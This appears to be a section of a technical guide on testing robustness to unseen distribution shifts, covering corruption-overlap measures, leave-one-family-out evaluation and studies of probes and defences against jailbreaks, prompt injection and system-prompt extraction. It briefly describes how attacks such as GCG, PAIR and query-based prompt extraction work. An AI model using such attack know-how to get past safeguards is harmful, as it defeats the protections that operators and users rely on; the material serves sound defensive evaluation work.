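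Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ stand for features that do not determine the label, such as weather or colour. Put the features that occur in only one of the distributions into a set $S$ and those that occur in both into a set $T$. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

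Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose all training images show clear weather and 40% of test images show fog. Only fog is in $S$, so $D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Now suppose half of the images are red and half are green in both distributions. In training, 90% of red images belong to the first of two classes, but in the test only 10% do, and the reverse holds for green. No feature is new, so $D_{\text{div}} = 0$. For each colour the sum over labels is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ and the square root is 0.5, which gives $D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$.

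Nobody knows the relevant features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples. They then estimate how densely each set covers the features the network has learned, and use those densities to approximate the two integrals. Measured this way, ImageNetV2 has a noticeable correlation shift from ImageNet, even though the two datasets look almost identical to a person.

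The distinction matters because a training method can help with one type of shift and hurt with the other. Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods designed for unfamiliar data with ordinary training. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ordinary training, lost a point where it did worse, and got zero for a near-tie. Three methods had a positive total on the four diversity-shift datasets and two on the three correlation-shift datasets, but none did on both. One method, VREx, scored 56.3% on handwritten digits with misleading colours, against 29.9% for ordinary training, but 40.7% against 42.6% on wildlife photographs from new locations. The digit result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used test data to choose among versions of each model.

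An evaluator who withholds only new features could therefore rank models differently from one who withholds broken associations. Leaving out a collection is also not enough to test broken associations. Ye and colleagues kept the original training and test splits for datasets such as the coloured digits, because holding out each part in turn would have destroyed the reversal that the test depends on.

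### Measuring overlap by training on one shift and testing on another

Instead of guessing which shifts belong together, an evaluator can measure whether training on one helps with the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, do this for a pair of image corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ in six steps:

1. Make two corrupted copies of the training set, one for each corruption.
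2. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings: $m_1$ with $c_1$ added, $m_2$ with $c_2$ added, and a standard one on clean images only.
3. Make two corrupted copies of the test set.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test set and both corrupted ones.
5. For each network $m$ and corruption $c$, divide corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy to get the robustness score $R_c^m = A_c / A_{\text{clean}}$.
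6. Combine the scores into the overlap

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the improvement from training on the other corruption divided by the improvement from training on the tested one. Identical corruptions score 1. A score of 0 means that, on average, training on one corruption did not help with the other.

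In an invented example, the standard network scores 0.40 on $c_1$ and 0.50 on $c_2$. Training on $c_1$ raises these scores to 0.90 and 0.70, and training on $c_2$ raises them to 0.50 and 0.90. The first fraction is $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$ and the second is $0.10/0.50 = 0.2$, so the overlap is their average, 0.35. For a holdout that trains on $c_1$ and withholds $c_2$, the 0.5 is more relevant than the average, because training on $c_1$ gives half the improvement on $c_2$ that training on $c_2$ directly would give.

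Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using two network architectures, and got very similar results from both. This took 30 trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The kinds of noise overlapped strongly with each other, and also overlapped with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture. ImageNet-C's official families therefore make poor holdouts. If an evaluator withholds blur but leaves noise in training, the model still gains some protection against blur from the noise.

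Overlap probably depends on the training recipe as well as the shifts. Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap between noises when they left half of each training batch clean. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained only on uniform noise, with no clean images, failed to transfer to salt-and-pepper noise. It is therefore safest to measure overlap with the recipe that the holdout test will use.

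Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One paints a border of a single shade around the image, and the other covers part of it with a plain square. Three of four well-known robust models, including one trained with the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues, did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. On a scale relative to an older network, that model's error was 21 points lower than the ResNet-50's on noise, blur and pixelation, but 5 points higher with the border and 8 points higher with the square. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. This is also a sensible ideal for choosing a withheld family, though few shifts are likely to meet it exactly.

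### From pairwise scores to families

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues listed each of 40 corruptions' overlap scores with all 40, then used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group passed 0.5, which took six groups.

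Five groups clearly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. The sixth is a mixture of corruptions that overlap much less with one another, and the researchers expect that a longer list of corruptions would have split it up. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 existing models lost on each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same group and 0.10 between corruptions in different groups.

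Evaluators can also use these correlations to define the groups directly, which is useful when retraining is too expensive. Suppose an evaluator tests 21 chat models on five shifts and correlates the increases in failure rate. The numbers below are invented.

| | Misspelling | Encoding | New language | Role-play | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misspelling** | 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
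| **Encoding** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **New language** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| **Role-play** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Template** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 |

The rule links two shifts if their correlation is at least 0.6, and each linked set is a family. This gives three families: misspelling with encoding, role-play with template, and new language alone. At a threshold of 0.5, new language also links to encoding, which leaves two families. At 0.7, only role-play and template stay together, which makes four families.

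The threshold determines which shifts an evaluator must withhold together. At 0.6, the evaluator can withhold new languages and leave encoding in training. At 0.5, the evaluator must also withhold misspelling and encoding, which will probably make the test harder. The families also depend on the linking rule. Misspelling and new language have a correlation of 0.45, so they share a family at 0.5 only because both are linked to encoding. A rule that required every pair to reach 0.5 would leave new language on its own.

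Twenty-one models are also too few to settle the question. With 21 independent models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.15 to 0.79, and models from the same developer are not really independent. The evaluator should fix the rule and threshold before seeing any holdout results, and ideally report the score under a second threshold. General ability can also inflate every correlation, so it helps to correct for each model's ordinary score first, as Taori and colleagues did.

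### Measuring distance and choosing dissimilar shifts

Mintun and colleagues wanted to compare shifts without training a network for each pair. They take a network trained without the transformations under study and record how a transformation $t$ moves the network's internal description $\hat f(x)$ of an image, averaged over many images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right].$$

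Two transformations are similar if they move the description in a similar way. The distance from a set of training transformations $p_a$ to a test corruption $p_c$ is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}}\left\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample from $p_a$. They call it the *minimal sample distance*. It depends on the closest training example and ignores all the others.

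Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. A network can evidently learn a corruption from rare examples, so removing 95% of a family from the training data probably isn't enough to make it unseen.

Mintun and colleagues also trained networks with 512 combinations of simple transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. It was much weaker for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, so an evaluator who relied on the distance alone could easily put those three in the wrong family.

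They then built a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, each at ten strengths, and kept the images recognizable to people.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions at five strengths each, accepting only sets on which an ordinary model's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
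3. They measured each candidate's distance from ImageNet-C.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by their average contribution to that distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the ten with the highest average.
5. From the possible choices of strength for those ten, they took the one whose error was closest to that on ImageNet-C.

The distance in step 3 is

$$d(\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}},\mathbb{C}_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \mathbb{C}_{\text{new}}}\left[\min_{c' \in \mathbb{C}_{\text{old}}} d_{\text{MMD}}(c,c')\right],$$

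where $d_{\text{MMD}}$ is the distance between the average positions of two corruptions. A new corruption gets a high score only if it is far from every old one. The researchers fixed this procedure before they looked at results for any of the training methods they planned to test.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. The table gives each method's advantage, which is the ordinary network's error minus the method's.

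| Training method | Advantage on ImageNet-C (points) | Advantage on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its advantage, but the size of the loss varied widely. AugMix, which blends several simple transformations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, were level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was more than four points better on the new set. The last three rows are a little less comparable because those models had already been trained with different settings.

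The new set does not seem harder in general. Five robust models that do not rely mainly on altered training images did not consistently do worse on it, and three did better.

Despite this careful selection, one of the ten corruptions, "blue noise sample", resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and every method improved substantially on it. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network, so almost all of their remaining advantage had come from those two corruptions. Evaluators should therefore check the results for each member of a withheld family before trusting the average.

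Nobody can list the training transformations for models trained on huge web collections. Li and colleagues instead compared image features from LAION, one such collection, with those of each test set using FID, a standard measure that is higher when images are less similar. The FID was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also argue that LAION-C is further from the training data because it is harder, but this is weaker evidence, since a test can be hard for other reasons.

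### A checklist for a defensible family

An evaluator should be able to answer yes to each of these before running the test:

- **Membership.** Does a written rule say which change puts an item in the family, and do two people who apply it separately agree?
- **Single placement.** Does every item belong to one family, with mixed items set aside for a test of combined shifts?
- **Same task.** Is the correct answer unchanged, and can people or a specially trained model still find it?
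- **No near-copies.** Has someone searched the training data for the closest examples, instead of comparing averages?
- **Low overlap.** Does training on the remaining families give little of the benefit of direct training, by a threshold set in advance?
- **Type of shift.** Does the report say whether the family brings new features, changes familiar associations, or both?
- **Several members.** Does the family contain different versions from more than one source, so that one odd dataset cannot decide the result?
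- **Comparable difficulty.** Does an ordinary model find the withheld and published families about equally hard?

For language models, evaluators are more likely to have to skip the overlap check than any other, because it requires retraining. They can reasonably use correlations across existing models instead, if they say so in the report.

### No list of families is complete

Even with finer categories, the next real failure may still belong to a family nobody has thought of. Maple and colleagues concede a similar limit for jailbreaks, because the possible attacks combine many choices and a benchmark can only sample them.

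Some evidence suggests that families can be useful without being complete. In their second paper, Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of small benchmarks from their six groups and checked how well each one predicted the accuracy that 21 models lost on five natural shifts, such as sketches and objects in unusual positions. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Spreading the corruptions evenly across groups also helped. The largest balanced benchmarks, with 18 corruptions, reached 0.748, compared with at most 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

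These gains are modest, and on ImageNetV2 the older benchmark predicted better than the new ones. Still, covering more of the known families did improve predictions about shifts outside the list, which the sceptic doubts. An incomplete list can also refute a claim of general robustness, because failure on one well-made withheld family is enough, though it can't prove the claim even if the model succeeds on ten.

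An incomplete list also needs a rule for handling items that fit no existing family. When an attack fits no category in the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues first describe what is new about it and look for other attacks that use the same technique. They add a branch only if it improves the classification, and they leave earlier items in place so that old and new results stay comparable. An evaluator should test existing models on such an attack promptly, because it stops being a held-out family once developers start training on it.

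## Leaving out one family at a time when the model can be retrained

An evaluator who controls training can test generalization to an unseen family of shifts by removing that family from the training data, training the model, and testing it on that family. *Leave-one-family-out* testing repeats this for every family. One extra training run on all the families shows how well the same recipe does when it has seen the family being tested, which helps separate unfamiliar families from ones that are simply hard.

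### The procedure

Call the families $F_1,\dots,F_K$, and let $M(f,S)$ be the score of model $f$ on test items $S$, with higher scores better.

1. Write down the families, the score and the training recipe before training anything, and delete items that appear in more than one family.
2. Split each family $F_k$ into a training part $T_k$, a validation part $V_k$ and a test part $S_k$. Put variants of the same original item in the same part.
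3. Train a reference model $f_{\text{all}}$ on $T_1,\dots,T_K$.
4. For each $k$, train a new model $f_{-k}$ on every training part except $T_k$. Start from the same weights as the reference run, and never from the finished reference model, which has already seen $F_k$.
5. Score both models on the same items, which gives $s_k^{\text{in}} = M(f_{\text{all}}, S_k)$ and $s_k^{\text{out}} = M(f_{-k}, S_k)$.
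6. Subtract to get the *inclusion gain*, $G_k = s_k^{\text{in}} - s_k^{\text{out}}$.
7. Report the scores for every family as well as the average.

This takes $K$ training runs plus the reference run. Removing a large family also leaves less training data, which can lower the score on its own. The evaluator can correct for that by adding more items from the remaining families to the smaller training sets.

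Inclusion gains are easy to misread without the underlying scores. In this invented example, a developer trains a chatbot to handle four families of attack, and the score is the percentage of attacks the chatbot handles safely.

| Family | Before safety training | Trained with the family | Trained without it | Inclusion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| Encoding | 50 | 94 | 58 | 36 |
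| New language | 85 | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| Hidden instructions | 30 | 42 | 40 | 2 |

Role-play is the clearest success, because training on the other three families produced 51 of the 55 points that direct training produced. For encoding, the other families produced only 8 of 44 points, so most of the reference model's good score there comes from training on encoding itself. The gain for new languages is small partly because the chatbot was already fairly safe in them. Hidden instructions have the smallest gain, but only because the training barely works on them even when it includes them. The average gain of about 11 points is not representative of any of the four families.

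The generalization gap compares one model's failure rates on two sets of items, which may differ in difficulty. The inclusion gain avoids this problem by comparing differently trained models on the same items. Its weakness is that the models $f_{-k}$ are trained only for the test, while the developer will normally release $f_{\text{all}}$. The results therefore show how models trained with this recipe handle a family left out of training, and they apply to the released model only by inference.

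### Choosing settings without looking at the withheld family

An evaluator spoils the test by using scores on the withheld family to choose settings such as the learning rate, when to stop training, or a detector's alarm threshold. Suppose 20 settings would all truly score 70% on the family. With 400 test items, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74%, overstating robustness by about four points. If the settings do differ, choosing the best one also favours whatever happens to suit this one family.

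Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for coping with unfamiliar data is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing settings. They work with *domains*, groups of data from different sources or styles, which play the part of families here. Their testbed, DomainBed, offers three rules:

| Rule | How it chooses settings | Is the withheld domain still unseen? |
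|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Best score on spare data from the training domains | Yes |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | Best average score when each training domain takes a turn outside training | Yes |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Best score on data from the withheld domain, with at most 20 queries | No |

The first rule takes little compute but favors settings that do well on familiar domains. The third is useful only for showing how much better the chosen settings could have been.

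The size of this leak matters because the differences between methods are small. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods on seven benchmarks under equal conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than one point. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues found that choosing the model using target data raised the measured accuracy of ordinary training by 2.7 points on PACS and 3.6 on VLCS, two older image collections with four domains each. A researcher who used the oracle rule for a new method but chose the baseline without target data could report a sizeable gain due entirely to the choice of rule. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) also concludes that the selection strategy matters at least as much as how a method controls a model's complexity.

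*Nested hold-out* applies the second rule inside the leave-one-family-out test. To prepare the test on family $k$, the evaluator puts $k$ aside, and then takes each remaining family $j$ out of training in turn to compare the candidate settings $h$:

$$h_k^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} M\left(f^{h}_{-\{j,k\}},\, V_j\right).$$

Here $f^{h}_{-\{j,k\}}$ is a model trained with settings $h$ on everything except families $j$ and $k$. The evaluator then trains a model on all families except $k$ with the chosen settings and scores it once on $S_k$. If the chosen settings differ between families, each family needs a reference run with its own settings. Otherwise the inclusion gain will also include the effect of changing the settings.

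With six families and ten candidate settings, the formula gives 300 inner runs. Only 150 are needed, because a model trained on neither $j$ nor $k$ can be used both when $j$ is the test family and when $k$ is. The six final runs and the reference runs are extra. All this may take an afternoon for a small classifier, but it is usually infeasible for a large language model. A sensible substitute in that case is to fix the settings in advance from earlier work that did not use these families.

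Even with nested hold-out, test results can still influence the choice of settings. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, points out that researchers may have used earlier test results to decide which range of settings to search. This is hard to rule out on a benchmark that a field has used for years.

### Withholding two families at a time

Leave-one-family-out tests each trained model on a single unseen family. Zhang and colleagues call this a compromise that researchers have to make because their collections contain only a few domains. A deployed model has to handle many unfamiliar conditions with one set of weights. The spread of scores across families is also hard to interpret, because each score comes from a different model trained on different data. Yu adds that the usual protocol lets researchers pick different settings for each test domain,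 which nobody can do for a model they release only once. Yu recommends testing every trained model on several domains.

NICO++ makes this possible for photographs. It contains about 232,000 images of 80 kinds of object, such as dogs and bicycles, in contexts such as grass, water and dim light. Six of the contexts that all the objects share are public. Zhang and colleagues withhold two at a time, so three training runs cover all six. They also report results for an "oracle" network trained on other images from the test contexts. Subtracting the ordinary network's score from the oracle's gives an approximate inclusion gain, which is exact only if the oracle also trained on everything the ordinary network did.

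| Withheld together | Context | Ordinary training without it | Oracle | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Autumn | 81.9% | 91.2% | 9.3 |
| | Rock | 79.8% | 90.0% | 10.2 |
| Second run | Dim light | 72.4% | 89.3% | 16.9 |
| | Grass | 82.3% | 90.3% | 8.0 |
| Third run | Outdoor | 76.8% | 88.6% | 11.8 |
| | Water | 71.0% | 86.2% | 15.2 |

The oracle's accuracy varies little between contexts, so water and dim light are hard mainly because they are unfamiliar. The average difference is 11.9 points, of which the best of 19 special training methods recovered 1.9. Several of the methods did worse than ordinary training.

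Withholding disjoint pairs halves the number of runs, but each model has one family fewer to learn from. An evaluator could instead withhold every possible pair, which takes $K(K-1)/2$ runs: 15 for six families and 136 for 17. The extra runs show whether training on one family had prepared the model for another. If the score on $j$ is much lower when $k$ is also withheld, the model had learned most of what it needed for $j$ from $k$, and the two probably belong in one family. Nested hold-out already trains these pair models, so an evaluator who uses it can make the comparison with almost no extra computation.

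### A worked case with malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie*, which reported the gap described earlier between ordinary splits and withheld datasets, is the most detailed example of this kind of test for language-model safety. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that applies learned weights to a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. Two of the datasets use the same password-protection prompt, so Fomin merged them and withheld each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

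The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 was for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. With three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets have official test splits, which permit a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Content | Dataset in training | Dataset withheld | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
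| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

In the Enron row, the probe falsely flags fewer than one email in 100 when it has trained on other emails from the archive, and about one in six when it has not.

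These gaps are not quite inclusion gains, because the two columns use different items. For Mosscap, the first figure comes from an official test set of 27,728 prompts and the second from a separate pool of 10,114. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the standard error of its first figure is nearly four points, which is larger than the gap.

The overall AUC may be low partly because it pools scores from different probes. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 because AUC needs both malicious and harmless prompts, and six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Pooling compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the probes' scores are scaled differently, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The scales do seem to differ, since the best alarm threshold was 0.01 for some withheld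 datasets and 0.73 for another. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a better mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

If anything, the true gap is probably larger, for two reasons. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so withholding a harmless dataset did not remove all of its contents from training. For the comparison across language models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by the overall score on withheld datasets, which nested hold-out would have prevented. This choice can matter, since held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and position in Llama-3.1-8B.

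A good result for one language model also does not necessarily carry over to another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, was withheld from training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Finding the shortcuts

A probe can exploit a dataset's identity only if the activations reveal it. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

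To find the features responsible, Fomin checked how far a feature's weight in the probe shrinks when a dataset leaves the training data. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$, its *retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset was responsible for the feature's weight, and a negative retention means that the feature switched to counting towards the opposite verdict. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.03. One real feature had a retention about that low without Jayavibhav, although its firing rates would have made it look trustworthy because it fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

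Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classifies these as shortcuts. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, with 14% of the features below 0.3 and 56% below 0.7. The minimum also tends to fall as a collection grows, because each added dataset is another chance for the weight to drop. Retention values from collections of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A feature with low retention is also not necessarily spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

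Deleting the 14 features hardly changed performance on withheld datasets, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the detector so that its internal representation no longer reveals the source dataset. Their effects on the overall held-out score ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst remedy erased the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the source. It raised accuracy on one withheld dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, while erasing random directions did almost nothing. This suggests that some of the information identifying a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so a method can't simply remove it. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively,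 and better versions may exist.

### Withholding a dataset or a whole category

A withheld dataset can still have close relatives in training. Fomin checked this by removing whole categories:

| Category | Datasets in it | Accuracy, one dataset withheld at a time | Accuracy, whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
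| Indirect prompt injection | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | Five datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of plain requests for harmful content, and their prompts are close together in activation space. Holding out only one let the probe learn the same kind of request from the other. With both held out, the probe missed more than half of the harmful requests, so the 71.1% mostly measured whether it could handle a new collection of a familiar attack.

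The small changes in the other rows are harder to interpret. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin classes them as mixed datasets, not jailbreak datasets. If they stayed in training, the probe still saw plenty of jailbreaks, and the 69.8% result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. The average for indirect injection hides changes in individual datasets. For example, accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets in the category were removed from training. Some figures in the first column also differ from what the paper's main results imply (about 68% for indirect injection, for instance), so the two columns are safer to compare with each other than with other results.

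Fomin prefers withholding one dataset at a time, partly because accuracy varies more within categories than between them. Tested this way, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, a difference that a category average would hide. But an evaluator can withhold the whole category and still report each dataset separately. For a claim about unseen kinds of attack, the category is the better unit to withhold, provided it contains every dataset with that kind of attack.

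### When the score on unseen attacks is nearly perfect

Two later papers report excellent results on attacks that were absent from training. These results could mean that the models generalize to new kinds of shift, or that the attack families are more alike than their names suggest.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. An attacker may send dozens of innocent-looking questions and piece the instructions together from the answers. AdvGuard links each question to the most similar earlier one and passes suspicious clusters to a small neural network. The researchers withheld each of four attack families in turn from training and validation. The network caught 99.9% of the attack clusters from one withheld family and all of those from the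 other three, with no false alarms.

That follows the leave-one-family-out procedure, at least for the attacks. However, the network's only inputs are how similar the linked questions are and how the links are arranged, not the text of the questions. The four families generate questions by paraphrase, optimization, a trained attacking agent and random mutation, but all of them tend to produce many similar questions, so they may well amount to a single family for this network. A harder test would withhold attacks whose questions have little in common, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attacks need not stay similar in meaning.

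The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because the researchers split the harmless prompts at random instead of holding out whole sources, so the test contained familiar kinds of harmless text. The test was probably also easier than real traffic. When the researchers mixed attacks into streams of ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught as few as 91.1% of the attack queries in a stream and raised false alarms on up to 3.4% of the harmless ones.

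*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defends a language model by strengthening or weakening the output of selected *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. The researchers trained on three types of attack, correctly tuned their settings on only those three, and tested on nine. With 30 training examples, half of them harmless, five defended models rejected an average of 96.6% of the harmful prompts. With 120 examples, they rejected 99.1%.

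These averages include the trained types, and they also start from a high base, because the undefended models already rejected about 71%. The results for OpenChat-3.5, which had the weakest defences to begin with, are more informative:

| Attack | In training? | Rejected, no defence | Rejected, AttentionSwitch (30 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 48.9% | 74.0% |
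| GCG | Yes | 35.3% | 94.9% |
| Five other optimized attacks | No | 28.1% to 52.3% | 90.6% to 97.5% |
| PAIR | No | 30.2% | 82.1% |

GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply. The five other optimized attacks also use gradients to search for such strings, and one of them extends GCG. By the standards of the previous section, all six belong to one family, which training on GCG had already covered.

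PAIR, by contrast, has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary language until the target complies. Rejection of PAIR attacks rose by 52 points, which is real evidence that the defence carries over, although the human-written jailbreaks in training may have helped. No run included PAIR in training, so we can't tell how much including it would add. A better split would withhold GCG and its five relatives together and train on the other three types.

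With AttentionSwitch, the models still gave helpful answers to 97.7% of harmless requests. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected 96.1% of the attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of harmless requests.

### A new topic or a new benchmark

The difficulty of a leave-one-out test depends on how much else changes along with the held-out family. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, to distinguish human from machine writing. Their main collection, MAGE, covers ten domains, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and includes text from 27 language models. They first withheld one domain at a time, which changed the topic but kept the same language models. They then tested detectors on different benchmarks, where the topic and the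 language models could both change.

Besides AUC, they report the share of machine text that a detector catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of human text. For the detector trained on MAGE:

| Test | AUC | Machine text caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, all domains in training | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, withheld domains (average of ten) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.931 | 52.9% |
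| MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic writing) | 0.718 | 3.8% |
| HC3 (answers by people and ChatGPT) | 0.988 | 89.6% |

A good score on withheld domains therefore did not guarantee a good score on FAID or MIRAGE. But testing on a different benchmark does not always involve a larger shift. The detector did better on HC3 than on MAGE itself, possibly because both include answers to questions from the same Reddit forum and HC3 has text from only one language model.

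The AUC also makes the failures look milder than they are. On withheld domains, the detector gave 60.4% of human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written, so anyone using a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly flag most of them. Even the 58.8% in the table makes the detector look better than it is, because the 1% threshold comes from the withheld domain's own labelled texts.

Adding more training sources helped less than one might hope. Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on three benchmarks together and tested them on the fourth:

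| Withheld benchmark | AUC, trained on it | Best AUC, trained on the three others | Best AUC, trained on one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.868 | 0.828 |

For FAID, training on MIRAGE alone worked better than training on all three. The results in the last two columns are somewhat inflated, because each column reports whichever of several detectors did best on the withheld benchmark. The researchers also ran these experiments with only one random seed.

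They also tried to improve the detector by adapting a second version to each new domain with ten labelled examples of each class, then combining it with the original. This raised the share of machine text caught on MAGE's withheld domains from 58.8% to 69.0%, but those domains were no longer unseen, because the adaptation used labelled examples from them. They had also compared several ways of combining the detectors on these domains and kept the best. On HC3, which they hadn't used in that comparison, the chosen combination raised the share caught from 89.6% to 92.1%. HC3 left less room to improve, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much of the gain on MAGE came from choosing the best combination.

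## Testing a finished model with families its developer has not seen

Most evaluators receive a model that is already trained, so they cannot use leave-one-family-out testing. When they call a family "withheld", they are claiming that the developer neither trained the model on this kind of shift nor used results on it to choose between versions. They can rarely prove this, but they can collect evidence for it.

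| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
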